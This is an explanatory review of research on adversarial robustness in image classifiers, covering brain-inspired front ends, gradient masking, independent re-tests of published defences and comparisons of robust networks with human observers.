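Training on stylised and noisy images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 14 points, but raised accuracy under adversarial attack by less than one point. It is unclear how much of the 14-point gain came from the stylised images. The small gain under attack suggests that neither stylisation nor noise helps much against adversarial perturbations, even at perturbation budgets far below the usual ones.

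Shape use and robustness are correlated across many networks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 ImageNet networks with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255 and compared the results with 106 benchmarks of brain similarity, human-like behaviour and task performance. Average benchmark scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant effect at the others. Benchmarks of shape use were among the strongest predictors, but robustness might produce shape use instead of the reverse. An attacker with a small budget can alter fine texture much more easily than an outline, so learning to resist attacks could lead a network to rely more on shape.

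### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

The fourth network in the table imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Dapello and colleagues got the idea from comparing 30 networks. They measured how well each network's activations predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and how accurate the network was under weak attacks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

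They then replaced the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1, which processes an image in three stages:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation in a small part of the image. The researchers drew the filters' settings from distributions measured in V1.
2. Half of the units act like simple cells and output only positive responses. The others act like complex cells, which respond to stripes regardless of their exact position.
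3. It adds random noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. Real neurons vary from one viewing to the next in roughly this way.

The rest of the network trains normally on clean images, with the noise on during both training and prediction. Random noise can mislead an attacker who computes a single gradient, so Dapello and colleagues adapted the attack to average ten gradients at each step. They also checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that a large enough allowed perturbation reduced accuracy to zero.

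The front end almost matched adversarial training under these attacks, and its clean accuracy was 9.3 points higher. But the comparison depends on the attack budget, because the adversarially trained network learned to withstand changes of 4/255, while the largest L-infinity change in the test was 1/255.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with small three-layer networks and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They also averaged ten gradients at each of 20 steps.

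| First layer | Noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| V1 filters | neuron-like | 58.66% | 9.47% |
| V1 filters | uniform | 63.75% | 0.00% |
| V1 filters | none | 64.42% | 0.93% |
| Random fixed filters | neuron-like | 68.26% | 0.07% |
| Wavelets | uniform | 56.27% | 20.74% |
| Wavelets | none | 76.44% | 0.04% |
| Learned, with adversarial training | none | 58.07% | 31.49% |

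At this budget, the network with the V1 front end was less accurate than guessing, and 22 points less accurate than a similar network trained adversarially. AutoAttack alone would have hidden this difference, since it left the V1 network with 27.57% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 26.18%. Each network is judged by its lower result across the attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that the version of AutoAttack for networks with random components contains only gradient-based attacks, which gradient masking can defeat. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks with V1 front ends from their comparison because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated these networks' robustness.

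### Filters or noise

On ImageNet, removing the noise eliminated most of the front end's benefit. Accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary network. When Dapello and colleagues instead added the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 after the first block, they got less than half of the full gain. Su and Kempe report the same interaction at 8/255, where the V1 filters and the neuron-like noise each gave almost no robustness alone.

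The noise helps mainly during training. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched it off for both the attack and the prediction, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. The later layers had evidently learned to produce stable outputs when their inputs varied. This is similar to the first idea for defence, smooth predictions, although the inspiration came from biology.

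A close match to the brain seems to matter little for adversarial robustness. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of from the measured distributions, changed accuracy under attack by only 0.4 ± 0.8 points, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a similar effect on TinyImageNet, a relative drop of 8.72% in robustness to corruptions.

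The form of the noise may not matter either, at least at small budgets. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that the ImageNet network was only slightly less robust with plain Gaussian noise. In Su and Kempe's test at 8/255, the V1 filters needed neuron-like noise, but the wavelets were more robust with uniform noise. Their wavelet layer uses a fixed formula, with no data from animals, to split an image into patterns of different sizes and orientations. It still kept more than twice the accuracy of the V1 front end.

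### Neural recordings and human judgements

Brain recordings can also change what a network learns. In joint training, the network learns both to classify images and to predict how recorded neurons responded to images. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network trained on ImageNet and on recordings from macaque V1, which relied more on the salient parts of an image than on noise. Dapello and colleagues cite a related experiment in which Li and colleagues (2019) pushed a network's internal representations towards those of mouse V1 and found that it became more robust to both noise and attacks on grey-scale CIFAR images. Dapello and colleagues object that this kind of training cannot show which properties of V1 are responsible for the added robustness.

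The link between robustness and brain similarity also depends on the brain area. Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any other trained network they tested. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with V4 and IT, later areas of the macaque visual system that are important for recognising objects, and found that they were no more similar to these areas than other networks were. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested robust networks on images designed to make them disagree with one another, and found that the networks can also disagree with people about what an image shows.

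People can also supply the training target directly. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) used maps on which people had marked the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. Their harmonization loss penalises differences between the human map and a map of the network's gradients at several resolutions. Both classification accuracy and agreement with people improved. The loss specifies where the gradient should be large but, unlike the alignment loss of Ganz and colleagues, it does not specify which way each pixel should change. This may not be enough for adversarial robustness, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gained none by matching only the size of the gradient to an image's edges.

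In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher network to imitate people's similarity judgements, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities. The fine-tuned networks performed better on images that differed from their training data. Like the gains in accuracy and agreement that Fel and colleagues measured, this improvement was measured on images that were not chosen to make the network fail, so it cannot be compared with adversarial training at a given perturbation budget.

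### Filtering out fine detail

Low-pass filtering, which removes high spatial frequencies, might help because ordinary networks rely more on high frequencies than adversarially trained ones do, and because averaging many pixels cancels noise. Averaging over a window of 15 by 15 pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of 15 and removes almost all of a pattern that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255 from one pixel to the next. But if the attacker raises all 225 values by 8/255, the average also rises by 8/255. Filtering therefore forces the attacker to use broader patterns but does not reduce how much each pixel can change, so it helps only as far as the rest of the network resists those patterns.

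Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, built a first layer on this principle. They enlarged the filters of a ResNet20 from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels, increased their number from 16 to 256, and kept only the largest response in each 5-by-5 window. The filters are learned, so they do not have to compute averages. Without adversarial training, the new layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 12.41% to 55.14%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.26% to 83.09%.

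The attack budget was only 1/255, and an ordinary VGG16 (an older type of network) in the same study kept 43.83% accuracy at that budget. Suresh and colleagues also report that their ResNet20 beat an adversarially trained ResNet20, which kept 36.47%. But that network was trained on single-step attacks, and its clean accuracy was just 70.31%. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network, which had a different architecture, kept 83.2% at twice the budget.

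On all three of Suresh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with the new layer, the 40-step attack did slightly less damage than the single-step attack. This can be a sign of gradient masking, so the networks should also be tested with an adaptive attack, which Suresh and colleagues did not use. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, lowered accuracy by another three to five points. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how misleading such tests can be. A different trained front end in that paper lost only a few points of accuracy under a 50-step attack, but an attack designed to get around the masking succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

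On ImageNet, the filter layer gave no robustness by itself. Combined with single-step adversarial training at 4/255, it reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. The same training without the layer gave 26.17% under the 40-step attack but only 1.05% under AutoAttack. Since single-step training often collapses in this way, the layer may have helped by stabilising training rather than by filtering out the perturbation.

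Dapello and colleagues tested the effect of frequency more directly by removing the high-frequency filters from their V1 front end. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.9 points, mostly for noise and blur, but accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.7.

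## Independent attacks on published defences

Developers are usually the first to measure their own defence's robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it. When outsiders repeat the test with a stronger attack, the measured accuracy can fall to almost zero, usually because of gradient masking.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of gradient masking that follow from the design of a defence:

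- Broken gradients: some step of the computation has no useful derivative, for example because it rounds its input or causes numerical errors.
- Random gradients: the defence alters the image or the network at random for every prediction, so a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the prediction passes through a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans the image, and the derivatives shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

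Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, breaks the network's gradients. Its designers wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial perturbations. They replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore sees a flat loss, as they would if the network's predictions really were smooth.

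The encoding is far from smooth. Suppose the colour values are spread evenly and the attacker wants to raise them all. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attacker can push about 31% of the values across the next threshold, and each of these jumps by a tenth of the full range. The average change is still 0.031, the same as without the encoding, so the defence hides the direction of the worst perturbation but does not weaken it.

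Athalye and colleagues found a general way around each form. If a step has no useful derivative, the attacker substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws. If the defence runs a long iterative computation, the attacker reformulates the search to avoid differentiating through it. These are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designs them for a particular defence.

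### The 2018 review

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows some of the results. The attacks used L-infinity budgets of about 8/255, except those on the image transformations, which used an L2 budget.

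| Defence | Masking | Developers' figure | After re-test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding | broken | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | broken | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | broken and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning with a generative model | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack, more than the network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so that second network never learned to resist a strong one.

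The developers' own results sometimes suggested weaknesses in their defences. Perturbations transferred from another network had reduced the combined defence to 67% accuracy, compared with 80% under the direct attack, which was supposed to be stronger. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradients defeated their defence.

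Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

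They caution that these signs may not reveal every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had still begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not rely on masking.

### The leaderboard as an audit

RobustBench audits defences by applying the same strong attack to every network. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised networks, networks without usable gradients and networks with an optimisation loop, so the entry rules cover all three forms of masking. Several defences that met these rules still lost nearly all their accuracy under AutoAttack. The following three defences are on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255.

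| Defence | What training encourages | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Image-like Jacobians | input gradients that resemble images | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Manifold regularisation | similar outputs for randomly perturbed copies | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Clustering | clusters of similar images in the network's features | 91.03% | 0.00% |

The first defence comes from Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. They trained a second network to distinguish the classifier's input gradients from real images, and trained the classifier to fool it. Under projected gradient descent, they reported accuracy of 50.0% after five steps, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after 20, so accuracy was still falling fast when the test ended. The accuracy of their adversarially trained network had nearly levelled off, at 55.5%, 47.3% and 45.9% after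 the same numbers of steps. Part of the 15.5% came from the random noise they added to the training images, since noise alone gave 7.48%.

Chan and colleagues argued that their network did not mask its gradients, because it was still 76.7% accurate on perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained network. But in another of their transfer tests, perturbations made for a copy of their network with different starting weights reduced accuracy to 17.4%, almost as low as the direct attack did. The direct attack should have had a clearer advantage, which suggests that it made poor use of the network's gradients.

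In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of each image. They add a random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 to one copy, subtract it from the other, and penalise the difference between the two outputs. A second penalty discourages the network's units from switching on or off between the copies. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that their penalty controls average behaviour, while robustness depends on the worst case.

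Their method can still produce some robustness. One network kept 40.54% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 36.90% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 69.95%, about 21 points below the leaderboard network's. They also proved that 21.04% of test images were safe for a smaller network. A version with only the second penalty had 90.24% clean accuracy and kept 24.87% accuracy under the 20-step attack. That last figure is doubtful, given the leaderboard result for a network with similar clean accuracy.

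The defence in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) kept no accuracy under AutoAttack. It is based on a theoretical argument that a classifier assigning images to clusters has a radius within which its prediction is stable, and that training on a clustering loss tends to enlarge this radius. The defence may have failed because the clusters are in the network's feature space. As with prototype classifiers, the network may magnify a tiny change in the image beyond this radius.

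AutoAttack can also be too weak. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and repeating its gradient-free search from 30 starting points lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users if the gradient-free search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks.

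### Small gains that disappear

An adaptive attack sometimes lowers a defence's accuracy only slightly. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that simplifies its features around their average values. With MeanSparse, Bartoldson and colleagues' record network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack tailored to the added operation. The network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, so the tailored attack eliminated the apparent gain of 1.6 points. Another adversarially trained network with MeanSparse scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the tailored attack, compared with 71.07% for the original network.

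The remaining robustness evidently comes from adversarial training. These figures show that a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is weak evidence for a new component, since the component may only make the standard attack less effective. The figures are all upper bounds, and the networks were tested with different attacks, so they do not prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust.

### An ensemble inspired by eye movements

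A much larger claim came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They started from the observation that people never see an object as one fixed grid of pixels. The eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, and sharpness and colour vary across the field of view. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that seeing many slightly different views helps to make human vision robust, so they designed a classifier that receives several views at once:

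1. The program makes four copies of a CIFAR picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds noise, small random shifts, and slight changes in contrast and colour.
2. It stacks the copies into a single input with 12 colour channels instead of three. A ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, processes them together.
3. Simple linear classifiers make separate predictions from the network's intermediate layers.
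4. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions.

The third step relies on an experiment with an ordinary network. When the researchers attacked its final prediction, most intermediate layers still predicted the original class. A defence that uses predictions from many layers should therefore force the attacker to change many of them at once.

CrossMax is meant to prevent one overconfident layer from deciding the result. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gave that class. The class's final score is the third-highest of the resulting scores. If five layers end up with scores of 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 for "ship", the final score is −2. A slight change to the −3 or the −4 has no effect, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool those two layers. The deciding layer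 also changes as the attacker makes progress, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw as an advantage, but this too makes the gradient a poor guide.

They combined three of these ensembles and tested them with the version of AutoAttack for random networks, at a budget of 8/255. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 network on the leaderboard had 42.67%. Brief adversarial training raised their figures to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been records on both datasets. But the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so sampling error could shift those accuracies by about eight points in either direction.

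The network's gradients also looked human-aligned. Taking 400 gradient steps towards "apple" turned a plain grey picture into one that people could recognise as an apple. Similar steps turned the pear in a photograph into two apples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. They also thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients.

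### The re-test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained single ensembles with the official code and reproduced the high AutoAttack scores. They then found strong evidence of masking with two simple checks.

The researchers first plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient search easily gets stuck. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother. To test the attack itself, they then retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby, and ran the original evaluation again. It found a perturbation for only 60% of images, so its failure on the real defence was weak evidence that the defence worked.

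They then strengthened the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 steps of projected gradient descent | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made for a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
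| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each dataset | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from searching for perturbations with CrossMax replaced by a simple average, then applying them to the unmodified defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these perturbations should have failed. All the techniques were already known, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that careful use of existing ideas is now enough to break a defence.

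With 100 images, the sampling error is about ±6 points, far too small to explain a fall of 51 points on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network has almost no accuracy at this budget, so the defence may provide a little protection, although a stronger attack might remove that too. The re-test did not cover the combination of three ensembles or the adversarially trained versions, because their developers had not released them. The claims of 72% and 78% are therefore untested, but they rest on the same kind of evaluation that overstated the single ensemble's accuracy.

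The first version of the re-test contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the researchers corrected their results and added those of a second group that had tested the defence independently. They now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program. A false report of a broken defence is easier to expose than a false report of robustness, because anyone can measure whether a perturbation is within the budget.

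### Recognisable gradients without robustness

The re-test shows that human-aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues also cite ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable perturbations but little robustness under adaptive attack. Some of the successful perturbations against the multi-resolution ensemble also looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not.

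One reason is that the most convincing pictures came from very large changes. The pear became two apples under a limit of 128/255, sixteen times the usual 8/255. Such pictures show where the gradients lead over long distances, but robustness depends on whether any change within 8/255 can make the model misclassify the image.

Another experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests that the recognisable shapes came partly from using several resolutions. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, building each perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and adding noise and small shifts during the search. The results looked like the target objects, even though ordinary classifiers have almost no robustness. The gradient of their ensemble defence also combines contributions from several resolutions, so it could look like an object for the same reason.

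This means that inspecting a network's gradients cannot replace testing it with an adaptive attack. It does not refute the experiments in which Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have aligned gradients and improved their accuracy under AutoAttack, but those experiments also lacked an adaptive attack.

### What a credible evaluation reports

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none exists. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks removed more than four fifths of the accuracy the ensemble had kept under AutoAttack.

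When capable and motivated attackers repeatedly fail to break a defence, that is still useful evidence that it is robust. Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defences of this kind except adversarial training have eventually been broken. This is somewhat overstated, because the CURE network kept most of its robustness under AutoAttack. But adversarial training has withstood far more attempts to break it than any smoothness penalty or reward for human-like gradients.

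The failures suggest what developers should report:

- the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, without an artificial limit on computing time;
- an adaptive attack designed after the defence is final, aimed at every component that could interfere with gradients;
- accuracy for increasing numbers of steps and restarts, until it stops falling;
- accuracy for increasing budgets, until it reaches zero;
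- results from single-step, transferred and gradient-free attacks, to check for signs of masking;
- for a random defence, gradients averaged over enough draws that further averaging makes no difference;
- a test that the attack can find perturbations known to exist;
- the share of images that survive every attack, not the average over attacks;
- the number of test images and the sampling error;
- a separate check that every perturbation is within the budget;
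- the code and trained weights, so that others can try to break the defence.

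## Comparing robust models with human observers

The usual perturbation budgets are based on the assumption that changes within them do not affect people. Several groups have tested this by showing perturbed images to people. Others have compared robust networks with people on images far from any photograph, where robustness to small changes does not constrain the network's answers.

### Perturbations that sway people

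Nobody can compute the input gradient of a human brain, so an attacker has to make perturbations on networks and hope that they transfer to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once. A layer in front of each network blurred the edges of the picture more than the centre, as the eye does. The 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". The short exposure makes errors more common, so small effects can be measured. It also limits the brain's use of feedback connections, which the networks lack.

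Elsayed and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 setting and large enough for people to see the change. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its size and texture but no longer fitted the picture. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane that had been perturbed towards "dog". They conclude that perturbations which transfer well between networks also influence people who see them briefly.

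*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for an experiment with the same budget, classes and number of participants, possibly from the same data. Participants made more errors with the perturbation than with its upside-down version, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). When they had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rates were 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down version. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the perturbation may cause some of the effect by covering details that people need.

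Three more experiments, each with almost 400 participants, largely avoid this problem. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the picture showed neither. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget. People are therefore sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but only weakly, and a small bias in choosing between two similar pictures is a much smaller effect than misclassifying one.

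Forced-choice tests can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could anticipate how a network would label images made to fool it, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of this to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for these factors. One experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues makes such guesses harder by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same average colour.

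### Stronger effects from robust networks

Perturbations made on robust networks sway people far more than those made on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no flashes afterwards, and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

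At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations made using the network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations of the same size made using the ordinary network had little effect on people, as did blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same limit. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result. The starting picture also mattered little, with success rates of 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for pure noise.

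An L2 change of 30 is large by the standards of robustness tests. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about 20 levels. The usual ImageNet setting, an L-infinity budget of 4/255, allows an L2 change of at most 6.1. A budget of 30 is also ten times the one used to train the most effective network. People were still more robust than the networks, and the change had to be about twice as large for them to make errors as often as a second network of the same kind.

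These results support a link between robustness and human-like features. Adversarial training changes which directions in image space alter a network's answer, and the new directions also alter what people see. Training against larger attacks does not always strengthen this link, since the network trained with a budget of 10 was less effective at changing people's answers than the one trained with a budget of 3.

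It is less clear that people make a mistake in these cases. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unmodified picture. But if most people see a bird in a modified picture of a dog, and still do when they look for longer, the modification may have made it a picture of a bird.

### Human accuracy on AutoAttack images

Bartoldson and colleagues' record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when they attacked it with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. Three members of the team then labelled these perturbed images without a time limit and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. Afterwards they labelled the unmodified versions.

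The three people's average accuracy on the perturbed images works out at about 64%, 25% lower than on the unmodified images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network had, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set. The attack accounts for only part of the shortfall, because by the same figures the three people would have made at least 30% as many errors on the unmodified images.

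The researchers also had GPT-4 label the perturbed images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some of these no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle.

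A network that keeps the original label therefore disagrees with what people see on about 7% of the test set. To reach 100% robust accuracy at this budget, a network would have to be more stable than human vision, so 100% is a poor goal if the aim is to classify as people do. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind in both cases, so invalid images explain only part of its errors.

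Adversarial training can set the same questionable goal. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack used in training. Training on the altered picture with the label "horse" teaches the network to ignore a change that people notice.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate. The three raters knew the dataset well and belonged to the team whose scaling laws had predicted a similar ceiling. They never saw the 7,371 perturbed images that the network classified correctly, and any errors on those would lower the estimate. The attack was also designed against the network and only transferred to the raters, so one aimed at a particular person might cause more errors. Which images become invalid also depends on the network under attack. Perturbations made on robust networks mislead people most, so the share of invalid images may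 grow as networks improve.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

A network can share some of people's sensitivities and still draw the boundaries between classes elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. The researchers made each test image as follows:

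1. They picked two networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. A search program proposed inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling photographs.
3. Both classifiers assessed each picture. The program looked for pictures that minimised −log *p*₁(lion) − log *p*₂(race car), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities. This sum is small only if each network is confident in its own target.
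4. After eight or more searches for each combination, the researchers kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results. The method produced 1,008 images using six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. Participants had unlimited time, chose between the two target classes, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

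To measure how predictable people's answers are, the researchers predicted each answer from the majority of the other nine people who had seen the same image. This gives a lower estimate of the best agreement any model could reach. Including the person's own answer in the majority gives an upper estimate. The second column of results in the table shows a measure that also accounts for confidence.

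| Comparison with individual people | Agreement | Signed-rank similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four networks, on images made to divide them | 48.6–51.3% | 0.02–0.15 |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% | 0.28–0.52 |
| Human ceiling, on all images | 85.9–88.1% | 0.74–0.79 |

The average over the four networks in the first row has to be 50%, because each image was made to divide two networks and exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A network that judged as people do would have agreed with them on nearly all of its images, and in the researchers' simulations such a network reached 85.5% to 87.9%. The real networks stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people classified in the same way.

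The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. They came from the top of RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, excluding networks closely related to the original four. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Each of the original four agreed with a person about as often (64.6% to 72.0%) on images made to divide the other three. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to the network being attacked, but a gap of 14 points remains for untargeted networks.

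The researchers selected images on which robust networks disagree, so these percentages do not measure agreement on ordinary pictures. Networks with similar architectures and training probably share some of the difficulty. The images also lie outside the small neighbourhoods of photographs that adversarial training covers, so the result is compatible with the robust accuracies on the leaderboard. It shows that stable predictions near photographs do not determine where the class boundaries lie elsewhere, even though people largely agree on what they see there.

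### Confidence and the effect of more robustness

Simple agreement counts a confident error the same as a near tie, so Reznik and colleagues also used signed-rank cosine similarity. A person's answers become numbers from −3 to 3, where the sign shows the chosen class and the size shows the confidence. A network's answer is the difference between its two class scores. The program ranks the person's answers and the network's answers separately by size, restores the signs, multiplies the two signed ranks for each image, and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the sum of the squared ranks, which gives 1 for perfect correspondence and about 0 for no relation.

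Suppose a person's signed ranks for three images are 3, −2 and 1, and a network's are 3, 1 and 2. They disagree on the second image, where the network is least confident, and the similarity is (9 − 2 + 2)/(9 + 4 + 1), or 0.64. If the network were most confident about that image, with ranks of 2, 3 and 1, the similarity would be only 0.07.

On images designed to make the networks disagree, the two convolutional networks had a weak but statistically significant similarity to people (0.10 for the ResNet-101 and 0.15 for the ConvNeXt-L), while the two transformers had no statistically significant similarity. On this measure too, all 17 other networks scored above chance but well below the human ceiling.

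More robust networks did not agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues correlated both measures with the number of parameters, the clean accuracy and the accuracy under a 100-step attack. The six rank correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was significant. But with only 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

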